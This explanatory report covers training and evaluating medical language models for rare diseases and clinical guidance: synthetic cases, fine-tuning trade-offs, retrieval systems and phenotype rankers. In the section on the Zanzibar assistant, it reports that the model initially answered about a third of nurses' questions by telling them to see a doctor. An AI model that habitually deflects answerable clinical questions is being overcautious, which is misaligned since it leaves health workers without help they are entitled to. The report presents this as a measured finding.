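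A synthetic case describes an invented patient whose findings come from the recorded profile of a real disease. The team's software starts with Orphanet's list of the disease's findings and how often patients have them. It picks up to three frequent findings as the core of the case and adds others at random, with common ones more likely to appear. Real records are vague and incomplete, so the software replaces a few findings with broader terms, drops some, and adds confusing findings from diseases with similar profiles.

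GPT-4o turns the list into a patient's story without the disease's name, which makes it less likely to copy a textbook description. It is then given the name and corrects details that do not fit. The team created up to 30 such cases per disease.

In the first of two training stages, RaDaR learned to reproduce the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote for each case. If DeepSeek-R1 reached the wrong diagnosis, the team gave it the right one and asked it to try again. Some of the reasoning therefore supports diagnoses that DeepSeek-R1 did not reach on its own, and it may overstate the evidence for them.

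The second stage was preference training. The partly trained model attempted 4,750 cases four times each. The team used these attempts to make 14,250 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect response to the same case. Training then raised the probability of the correct response relative to the incorrect one.

### RaDaR's accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on 12,938 RareArena cases kept out of its training. When the cases were described only up to the point of confirmatory testing, its Recall@5 was 42.5%, compared with 38.4% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 28.5% for the medical model Baichuan-M2. With complete information, RaDaR reached 70.3%, again the highest score.

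GPT-4o's RareArena scores, given earlier, were higher (57% and 86%), but they are not comparable because the new test accepted fewer broad answers and had at most three cases per disease, which reduces the influence of well-known diseases. The new test also included only open models, so it does not show how RaDaR compares with the best commercial ones.

RaDaR's advantage on cases without confirmatory tests was larger for rarer diseases. It led the next-best model by 1.1 percentage points on diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000, and by 6.9 points on the rarest, which affect about one in a million. With complete information, it was roughly level with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and did not lead in every prevalence group.

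The team also used non-public records from four hospitals, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data. At three of the hospitals, it compared RaDaR with DeepRare, a system that combines a language model with medical databases and searches. RaDaR read the full text of each record, while DeepRare relied on phenotypes extracted from it. The table gives Recall@5, with a dash where there was no comparison.

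| Hospital | Cases | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, phenotypes only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| KK Women's and Children's, Singapore | 61 | 48.1% | – | – |

When RaDaR was given the full text, it beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 points. With phenotypes alone, it was slightly ahead at Peking Union and behind at the other two hospitals, so most of its lead came from the richer input. At Peking Union, the general models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.1% and 61.8% with the full text, only about 5 points below RaDaR. RaDaR has far fewer parameters, which matters to a hospital that cannot run a very large model.

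DeepRare's scores may be too low, because Chen and colleagues could not use one of its tools and had only part of its case collection. The smaller hospitals' results are also imprecise, since a score of 84% on 27 cases could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

RaDaR also did well on phenotype lists from published cases. On the collection that Reese and colleagues used, its Recall@5 was 48.2%, higher than that of the phenotype rankers in the same test. But in the earlier test by Reese's team, Exomiser's Recall@1 was below 48.2% and its Recall@10 was above it, so its Recall@5 could have been similar to RaDaR's.

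To test whether RaDaR could shorten the wait for a diagnosis, the team gave it the records of 113 patients one visit at a time. At each visit, it could suggest up to ten diseases. It named the right one before doctors recorded suspecting it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. On average, it was 1.9 months ahead. However, all 113 patients turned out to have a rare disease, so the study does not show how many needless tests the other suggestions might have prompted.

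### Whether the synthetic cases helped

Chen and colleagues tested how much synthetic cases contribute, using a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. The model reached 37.6% accuracy when trained only on real cases and 39.1% when trained only on synthetic cases. The full synthetic dataset is more than twice as large, so the similar accuracy does not mean that one synthetic case is as useful as one real case.

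Adding synthetic cases to the real training cases helped most on diseases with no real cases, where accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The real cases covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%.

More synthetic cases per disease gave better results, but with diminishing returns. With *n* cases per disease, for *n* between 1 and 30, accuracy on RareArena was roughly proportional to *n*<sup>0.082</sup>. Doubling *n* therefore raised accuracy by about 6% of its previous value, for example from 37% to 39%. The gains on hospital records were smaller and less certain.

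The method also requires a recorded description of each disease. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data because they lack a usable profile, and doctors would first have to describe more patients with them. A team could use the same method for Buruli ulcer or scrub typhus, but it would need a profile that reflects local patients. It would also need some way to teach the model how common the disease is in each district, because a model can't learn this from training data that has 30 cases of every disease.

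### Doctors with and without RaDaR

Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with doctors in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics. They recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. Each diagnosed five cases from Peking Union, first unaided and then with help. The control group could search the internet but not use language models, while the other group could use both the internet and RaDaR.

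| | Internet only (40 doctors) | Internet and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.44 percentage points compared with internet search alone (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), without taking noticeably more time. The plan called for 42 doctors per group, which implies that about six left the RaDaR group and two left the control group. Excluding them could bias the analysis, but probably not enough to explain the result. Even if those six had scored zero, the RaDaR group would have averaged 42%.

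The most worrying result is that doctors were confidently wrong more often with RaDaR, in about 33% of all cases compared with 20% without it. These figures are calculated from the error rates and the last row of the table. Doctors made more correct diagnoses with RaDaR, but also more mistakes that a doctor would be unlikely to question.

The trial did not compare RaDaR with another chatbot, so a good general model might provide some or all of the same benefit. The doctors were fairly junior, with a median of four years' experience, and every case was a rare disease. In an ordinary clinic, where most patients have something common, the benefit would be smaller and false suggestions would matter more.

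### New facts can damage old ones

RaDaR's gains on the rarest diseases suggest that fine-tuning can add medical knowledge, but experiments with simpler facts show why this is difficult. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, on questions such as where a town is located. They asked each question repeatedly, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

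The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the unknown examples but had become worse at facts it knew before. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on the best-known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

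The overall effect was close to a straight line:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Neither remedy suits a developer who wants the model to learn about an unfamiliar disease, because the unknown facts are the ones the developer is trying to add.

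Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to teach a model new facts without losing old ones. They reproduced the loss of old facts in newer models, including Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak as it learned 8,000 new ones. LoRA did not prevent this. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving too far from the answers of an earlier copy of itself, reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between words, preserved old facts but taught almost no new ones, so it is a simpler option for developers who only want to change how the model answers.

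The damage depended heavily on how closely the new facts resembled the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and taught the model which country each was in. A million of these facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas a million facts about places with random codes for names lowered it by at most 4. They explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which similar subjects share space:

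effect on an old fact ≈ learning rate × answer term × overlap between the new and old subjects

The answer term depends on how the new answer relates to the old one. If the pattern seen with places also holds for diseases, training a model on one inherited muscle disease could interfere with its answers about others with similar names and clinical findings. None of these studies tested this, so a hospital that adds a disease should also test the model on the diseases most similar to it.

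Fine-tuning can also make newly learned answers more likely in unrelated contexts, according to research described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). A model trained on hundreds of Buruli ulcer cases might therefore suggest that diagnosis for an ordinary graze. RaDaR's main tests would not reveal this error, because all the patients in them had rare diseases.

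Obscure facts may be especially poor training material. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models fine-tuned on less popular facts were less accurate than models fine-tuned on well-known ones. A rare-disease dataset consists largely of obscure facts, which is a reason to mix in common conditions that the model can already describe accurately.

### Losing general skills and sounding right too soon

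Training on medical text can also weaken skills that a chatbot needs, such as following instructions. One remedy is to merge the fine-tuned model with a general one by averaging their weights:

W<sub>merged</sub> = (1 − *t*) × W<sub>general</sub> + *t* × W<sub>medical</sub>

The developer chooses a value of *t* between 0 and 1 to set how much of each model to keep. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), merging a clinical model with Llama 3.1 8B largely preserved both clinical skill and the ability to follow instructions.

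In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen models to German medicine. They trained the models on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then used a more complex form of merging to combine each with its original version. General-purpose tests showed no severe loss of earlier skills.

The models learned the style of German medical texts before the medical content. An LLM judge compared their answers with those of the original models, and its ratings reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Scores on multiple-choice medical questions reached the same point after 3.5 billion. This comparison rests on a few models and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but other measurements support it. Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while those for factual accuracy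 kept rising.

A developer who stops training when the answers sound right may therefore stop too soon. But longer training does not guarantee better answers. On a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models scored higher at the end of training than their original versions.

### Copying another model's mistakes

A model trained on another model's answers learns that model's errors along with its knowledge. In *HuluOPD*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this with medical images. They trained two small models to imitate five specialist models, without showing them the correct answers. When both a small model and its specialist were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 72% of cases for one small model and 65% for the other, up from 55% and 44% before training.

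The small models still gained about ten times as much as they lost, mainly because the specialists were right on 78% of the questions. The balance could be much worse for rare diseases, on which the teacher may usually be wrong. RaDaR's team reduced this risk by taking diagnoses from case reports and disease databases. DeepSeek-R1 supplied only the reasoning, and the team discarded reasoning that ended in the wrong diagnosis.

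HelpMum's vaccination data had fewer safeguards against errors. GPT-4o wrote the answers from reliable web pages, but it could still have misread a storage limit or left out a condition, and no clinicians contributed to the dataset. Checking the cold-chain answers against the original pages might have caught any such errors before Vax-Llama was trained on them.

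## Retrieving guidelines and disease records

Retrieval augmentation gives a model the page that states, for example, how long a mixed vaccine keeps during a power cut, so the answer doesn't have to come from what the model learned in fine-tuning. The benefit depends on whether the software finds the right page and whether the model lacked the fact.

### From a question to a cited answer

The developer starts by choosing the sources and recording their dates. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches the guidelines of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The system uses the guidelines as they stood on 16 July 2025, so readers know its answers can't reflect later changes.

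*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) documents the whole procedure for an assistant that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device. Its 87 documents include World Health Organization and British guidelines, field manuals for poorly equipped clinics, and Tanzanian and Zanzibari standards.

Next, software splits the documents into passages. A split at a page break could separate a drug from its dose, so MAM-AI splits at headings and adds the chapter and section titles to each passage. This produces 63,650 passages, each labelled with its source, its page number and a code that the model can cite.

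An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These vectors form the index. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage:

similarity = (**q** · **p**) ÷ (|**q**| × |**p**|)

Here **q** is the question's vector and **p** is the passage's. This method can match "high blood pressure" with a passage about hypertension, but it may miss the exact name of a drug. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well and merge the two lists. *MDIA* (2026) describes a platform that does this with reciprocal rank fusion:

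score = 1/(κ + rank in first list) + 1/(κ + rank in second list)

The constant κ limits the advantage of a top position. If κ is 60, a passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other. A slower model, called a reranker, can then read the question together with each of the top passages and reorder them.

In a conversation, the latest message is often a poor search query. If the mother of the child with Buruli ulcer asks, "How long does he have to take them?", the software has to rewrite this as something like "duration of antibiotic treatment for Buruli ulcer in children". A language model usually does this using the earlier messages, so a wrong assumption in them can make it search for the wrong disease.

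Finally, the software adds the best passages to the model's input and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. MAM-AI uses three passages. Using more would raise the chance of including the right one, but would also add irrelevant text and slow the answer down.

### Editions, tables and drug names

National guidelines need extra preparation. Two editions of a guideline may differ in only one dose, so a search can easily return the older one. The developer can delete old editions, or store each edition's validity dates and filter by them before searching. Sources from different countries can also disagree. Ren traced 16 apparent model errors to contradictions between documents in MAM-AI's collection. Giving national guidance precedence over foreign guidance would settle some of these conflicts.

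Many guidelines are PDF files, and some are scans. Ordinary text extraction can run table cells together, so that the dose for a 10 kg child ends up next to the weight of a 20 kg child. MAM-AI uses a model that recognises page layout and recovers tables and headings, but someone should still compare the dose tables with the original pages. When a long table is split into passages, each passage should repeat the column headings.

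Health workers may also call a drug by a different name than the guideline does. A nurse might ask about Septrin when the guideline lists co-trimoxazole. With a list of local brand names and their generic equivalents, the software can search for both. The software needs similar preparation for questions in local languages. Ren withdrew an English and Swahili version of MAM-AI's instructions because nobody had evaluated the Swahili.

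### The assistant for Zanzibar

No published trial appears to isolate the effect of retrieving national guidelines in primary care in Africa, Asia or Latin America. MAM-AI offers some of the most detailed evidence, but a planned field test did not go ahead, so the results come from test questions. Ren used 312 vignettes that Kenyan nurses wrote. An LLM judge calculated the share of key facts in an expert's answer that also appeared in the assistant's, giving half credit for partial mentions.

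The assistant uses Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model small enough for a tablet. It gave 27.9% of the key facts with retrieval and 32.8% without it. About 16% of its answers were potentially harmful with or without retrieval. On a second set of health questions, retrieval lowered scores more for larger Gemma models than for the small one.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. The model originally answered about a third of the Kenyan questions by telling the nurse to see a doctor. Such replies fell to 3% after Ren told the model to address the user as a clinician and to give first-line treatment before advising referral. The share of key facts rose from 13.9% to 27.9%, but potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%.

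Ren concludes that the search works well and that the small model makes poor use of the results. The claim about the search is doubtful for the Kenyan questions. The collection contained at least one relevant passage for 96.5% of them, but the three passages retrieved averaged only 2.13 out of 6 for relevance. They were often on the right topic but lacked the facts the nurse needed. However, a better embedding model raised the share of relevant passages from 27% to 40% without improving the answers, which supports Ren's view of the small model.

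The wording of a question could change the answer. When a question described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the software found a passage on treatment, and the assistant named three suitable drugs. When the same question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the software found a definition and a student exercise, and the assistant recommended "an antiemetic" without naming a specific drug.

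The NICE system did better on a different measure, faithfulness, which is agreement with the retrieved text. *MDIA* cites 99.5% faithfulness for the system and a 67% reduction in unsafe responses. A faithful answer can still be wrong if the retrieved text is out of date or concerns another disease.

### Exam questions and invented facts

Retrieval should help most when a model doesn't already know the answer. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one from a drug to the disease it treats. They gave four OpenAI models questions in the style of the US medical exam, with and without access to PrimeKG, a public medical knowledge graph. They then built a second graph of invented drugs and diseases and asked the models multiple-choice questions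 about those.

| Model | US exam, alone | US exam, with graph | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

On the exam questions, the graph made no reliable difference to any model. A simpler search method did no better, and its largest effect was to lower GPT-4o mini's score by 3.4 points. The test had only 150 to 200 questions, so it could have missed a gain or loss of a few points. On the invented facts, the models did about as well as random guessing among four options without the graph, and answered almost perfectly with it.

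Another test combined 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in one graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly with or without the graph, and the graph helped only with the invented facts. The way the team built the two separate graphs therefore probably does not explain why results differed between the exam and the first set of invented facts.

This demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of benefit to patients. The team wrote the questions from the graph, so the answer was always there and the search never failed. A simple program that looked up the fact and matched it to an option, without a language model, also scored 100% on the mixed test. Invented drugs have no outdated guidelines, and a model cannot have learned anything false about them. The questions also named the drug or disease, whereas a patient describes symptoms. Both researchers are affiliated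 with Samyama, whose database software they used, so independent replication would be useful.

Real facts can be easier to guess than invented ones. The team asked which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without the graph, the models were right about 84% of the time because drug names contain clues. Names ending in "-penem", for example, belong to a group of antibiotics. The name of pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, has no such clue, and the models chose it in only 1 of 12 attempts without the graph but got it right with the graph.

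The case for retrieval is therefore strongest for local information that a model can neither learn in training nor guess, such as a district's case numbers or a clinic's drug stock. Published facts about ultra-rare diseases probably fall between the study's two extremes, because a model may have learned them only weakly or may be unable to recall them.

### General models and clinical search tools

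*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The study compared three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial tools that retrieve medical literature for doctors. The general models did better than the commercial tools.

According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on US exam questions, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On an easier version of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with doctors' grading criteria, GPT scored 88.0% and the two medical tools scored about 62%. The general models also did better on 100 real questions from doctors. Three doctors graded each answer without knowing which system had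 written it.

The real questions are the strongest part of the study, because the models may have been trained on the exam questions. But graders may have favoured the general models' fluent style when judging answers to the real questions. The exam results may also be unstable. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested GPT-5.2 on 500 questions of the same type, it scored 90.0% instead of the published 94.2%, which is almost the same as OpenEvidence's score.

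OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they stood by the results and had disclosed the relevant interests. A later preprint found OpenEvidence better than the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and had paid the doctors who graded the answers.

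Whichever result is right, the study cannot show whether retrieval helped or harmed OpenEvidence, because OpenEvidence and GPT-5.2 differ in their underlying models and instructions as well as in their use of retrieval. Isolating the effect of retrieval would require testing the same model with and without it.

### How a phenotype ranker scores a match

Phenotype rankers retrieve too, but they search with a list of findings and compare it with disease profiles. The Human Phenotype Ontology arranges findings in a hierarchy, so a program can tell that focal seizures and generalised seizures are both seizures. One early ranker, Phenomizer, gives more weight to findings that occur in few diseases. The weight is called information content:

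IC(finding) = −ln(diseases with the finding ÷ all diseases)

For each of the patient's findings, the program looks for the closest match in the disease's profile. It scores each match by the information content of the most specific term that covers both findings, then averages the scores.

Suppose a database has 10,000 diseases, of which 2,000 cause seizures (IC 1.6), 500 cause focal seizures (IC 3.0) and 20 cause a cherry-red spot at the back of the eye (IC 6.2). A patient has focal seizures and a cherry-red spot. Disease A causes generalised seizures and the spot, and disease B causes focal seizures but no eye problem.

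| Patient's finding | Score for disease A | Score for disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Focal seizures | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Cherry-red spot | 6.2 | 0 |
| Average | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Disease A ranks higher even though the seizure type doesn't match, because so few diseases cause the spot. Diseases with long profiles match more findings by chance. To correct for this, Phenomizer estimates the probability that random findings would score at least as high against each disease, and ranks the diseases by that probability.

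LIRICAL, a later ranker, applies Bayes' rule using the likelihood ratios introduced earlier. If 40% of patients with a disease have a finding and 2% of other patients do, the finding multiplies the odds of that disease by 20. The absence of the finding multiplies the odds by about 0.6 (60% ÷ 98%). The developer can set the starting odds to reflect how common each disease is locally.

Exomiser ranks genes using the patient's phenotype and genome. It gives each gene one score for how well the patient's findings fit the diseases linked to that gene, and another for how rare and damaging the patient's variants in it appear to be. Genes that score high on both rank highest. Without a genome, Exomiser can score only the phenotype match.

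All these programs need coded findings, and converting notes into codes can introduce errors. Wu (2025) describes cases in which "NPH" in a patient's notes meant a type of insulin, but an earlier dataset had coded it as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a brain disorder. A ranker would treat that code as strong evidence for the wrong diseases.

The disease also has to be in the database under a name the software can match. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports that only about 700 of the diagnoses in a collection of 3,562 uncommon cases match a database entry by exact name. Synonym lists would produce more matches. Case reports can add to a disease profile that has little detail, although a single report may describe an unusual patient.

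Curated profiles remain useful even though language models were trained on much of the same literature. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on 10,892 diseases in Orphanet. The models generally recalled few of the recorded findings but did better on the genes involved. Even so, LIRICAL ranked diseases almost as well with profiles written by the models as with the curated ones. Models could therefore help draft profiles for diseases that have none.

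### Retrieval for rare-disease diagnosis

*Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a large gain from retrieval in diagnosing the 121 diseases on China's first official list of rare diseases. The researchers gave models a description of each disease, without its name, and asked for a main diagnosis and five alternatives. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, included the right disease in 47.9% of its English answers without retrieval and 79.3% with it.

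However, the documents Qwen searched were ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. ChatGPT-4o had been right in 90.1% of cases, and the team deliberately left its mistakes in. Qwen therefore only had to find the matching description and copy the answer. It still failed to reproduce the stored main diagnosis in 14% of cases, and it missed one disease that it had diagnosed correctly without retrieval. It was also consistently wrong in the cases ChatGPT-4o had got wrong. The result is almost no evidence of how retrieval would help with a new patient.

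In a separate study from the infectious-disease review described earlier, Farquhar searched real sources instead. The system retrieved Orphanet records for 4,293 diseases and passages from published case reports. On 70 vignettes of ultra-rare diseases, it ranked the right disease first in 38 cases (54.3%), compared with 27 (38.6%) for the language model alone. Retrieval did not turn any correct answer into a wrong one.

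Farquhar also removed components one at a time (an ablation) to see how much each contributed. Removing phenotype matching worsened the results most, while removing the reranker improved them. The reranker was trained on general web pages, which may have suited it poorly to medical text. Farquhar first attributed 42.5% of the missed cases to failed retrieval and later 85%, so the true share is unclear. The system labeled 93% of its diagnoses highly confident, whether they were right or wrong.

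DeepRare is a larger system, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) first described in a preprint. It divides the work among language-model agents, which use more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources. It accepts free text, coded findings, genetic results or a combination of these, and returns a ranked list of diseases with references for the reasoning.

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, in the version *Nature* published in February 2026, reports tests of DeepRare on nine datasets covering 2,919 diseases. With coded findings alone, DeepRare's average Recall@1 was 57.18%, 23.79 percentage points above the next-best method. On 168 cases that also had genetic data, its Recall@1 was 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser.

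The 95.4% expert agreement with DeepRare's reasoning measures the accuracy of its references. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that ten specialists judged the references in 180 cases, with three specialists per case. A system can cite accurate references for the wrong disease, and DeepRare's first suggestion was wrong in about 43% of cases on average.

DeepRare's lead also doesn't measure the value of retrieval alone, because the system differs from its rivals in many ways. RaDaR scored higher than DeepRare when it could read full hospital records. When a system searches the literature, it might find the published report about the patient in the test, so testers need to block that report or use unpublished records.

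A developer can also train a model to search. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, which learned through trial and error when to look up information. It did substantially better on rare diseases than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and its developers attribute this to comparing cases with validated past ones. Ordinary fine-tuning often worsened results for patients from hospitals outside the training data.

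### When the right disease is not on the list

Many systems first retrieve a list of candidate diseases and then have a language model reorder it. Reordering cannot help if the right disease is missing from the list. In a 2026 BioNLP workshop paper, Elmofty and Leser compared retrieval from a disease database with a language model that could name any disease. On every rare-disease test they used, each method solved some cases that the other missed.

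The limit depends on the program that makes the list. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that considers only the top 30 diseases from its own ranker. The right disease was not among them for 340 patients in RareBench, about 30% of the total. LIRICAL ranked the right disease in its top 30 for 183 of those patients. Combining the two lists would have missed the right disease for only about 14% of all patients.

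*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* combines Phenomizer's top 100 diseases with up to ten from a language model that works independently. Each disease gets a score based on its position in the two lists:

score = *w*/(κ + rank from Phenomizer) + (1 − *w*)/(κ + rank from the model)

A disease receives no points from a list that omits it. A small neural network sets the weight *w* for each patient, based on features such as how closely the two lists agree and how well the top candidates fit the patient's findings. The table shows Recall@1.

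| Test | Phenomizer | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store, average of eight open models | 12.2% | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Phenopacket Store, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| RAMEDIS (metabolic diseases), average of eight open models | 15.5% | 25.7% | 35.7% |

Phenomizer's scores on Phenopacket Store are low because they include the milder correction for shared sources described earlier. Before this correction, Phenomizer scored 44.8%. Combining the lists added about 8 points with or without the correction.

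On RAMEDIS, giving both lists equal weight scored 35.6%, the same as choosing the weight for each patient. Combining lists did not always help. MedGemma 27B's score on RAMEDIS fell from 46.0% to 41.8% when it was combined with the much weaker Phenomizer.

A clinician can still inspect the evidence for most of the combined system's suggestions. In 90.8% of its correct diagnoses on Phenopacket Store, the disease was also in Phenomizer's top 100, with a record of which findings matched. When the system's top-ranked disease was not on that list, it was right only 10.3% of the time. The two lists together contained the right disease in only 55% of cases, so better weighting could not raise accuracy above that.

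### How retrieval fails

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) put 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US exam, to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Doctors and other medical experts identified the facts a good answer needed, then checked whether the retrieved passages contained those facts and whether the models used them.

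For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. The collection may lack the right page, or the search may have missed it. A tester can tell which by running several search methods and pooling the results. Ren did this for MAM-AI and found no relevant passage for 3.5% of the Kenyan questions. Only new documents would help with those, but better searching might help with the others.

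An *outdated page* is harder to detect because it looks like a good match. A page that still recommends streptomycin injections for Buruli ulcer is highly relevant to a question about treatment, and the model may quote it faithfully. Measures of relevance and faithfulness would both miss the error, so the developer has to check the page's date.

A model can also receive a relevant passage and not use it. GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited about a quarter. When GPT-4o had a passage with a necessary fact but didn't cite it, the fact appeared in 58.8% of its answers, compared with 63.2% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. The other passages may have led it to omit facts it would otherwise have included. Models sometimes contradict the correct passage. Ren gave Gemma 3n, a small Google model from 2025, the correct passages for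 2,989 questions, and 91 of its answers contradicted them.

*A wrong page can mislead the model*. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer. In a less obvious case, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, although the study had not examined safety. Overall, retrieval lowered GPT-4o's share of factually correct answers from 68% to 62%.

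Kim and colleagues then tried to improve retrieval. In the improved version, the model first reasons about the question, and the software uses this reasoning as the search query. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removes irrelevant passages. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to a model's accuracy without retrieval. The cases are diagnostic puzzles published in the medical journal *JAMA*.

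| Model | Medical questions, ordinary | Medical questions, improved | Published cases, ordinary | Published cases, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

GPT-5.4, the newest and most accurate model in the table, lost the most accuracy with ordinary retrieval. Its training data probably already covered most of what the passages contained, so relevant passages added little, while irrelevant ones could still cause errors. This might not hold for a new national guideline or a patient's own records, which these tests did not include.

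The improved version bases its search on the model's first guess, which is a weakness when the disease is rare. In one child's case, the first guess was parvovirus, a common childhood infection, so the software searched for that and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, which ticks spread. If a model doesn't suggest Buruli ulcer, the search could likewise miss the page that describes it. Searching with the patient's original findings as well would reduce this risk.

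Similarity scores are not reliable enough for software to filter out bad passages. Ren found that a relevant passage scored higher than an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In a test with Gemma 3n, the scores did no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer.

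## Working out which remedy a gap needs

Before paying for a remedy, a developer can find out which one a gap probably needs by asking the model the same questions repeatedly, changing one condition at a time, and recording which answers change.

### The tests

Local health workers write the questions and describe the patients they actually see, so that the set includes ordinary infected sores as well as Buruli ulcers. For each question, a local clinician writes the correct answer and marks the guideline passage that supports it. The developer then follows five steps:

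1. Ask each question unaided, with no documents and no added facts about the area.
2. Add the patient's district, the season and any recent travel.
3. Keep those facts and paste in the correct guideline passage.
4. Reword the question as a patient might put it, and translate it into the local language.
5. Repeat every step at least three times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days.

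| Pattern of answers | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | No gap on this question | None |
| Right in some repeats only | The model has the fact but recalls it unreliably | A prompt that makes it reason first |
| Right once the district, season and travel are in the question | Wrong sense of how common the disease is | A prompt that always includes these facts |
| Right only with the guideline passage | The fact is missing or out of reach | Retrieval, or fine-tuning where retrieval is impractical |
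| Wrong even with the passage | The model cannot apply the passage, or the answer key is wrong | A check of the key, then a stronger model |
| Right in English but not in the local language | Weakness in the language | A model that is better in that language, or fine-tuning on it |

Fine-tuning is the hardest remedy to assess by pasting a passage into the prompt. If the passage corrects the chatbot's answer, the model lacked a fact that fine-tuning might also supply, but only training the model would show how much of that information it retains.

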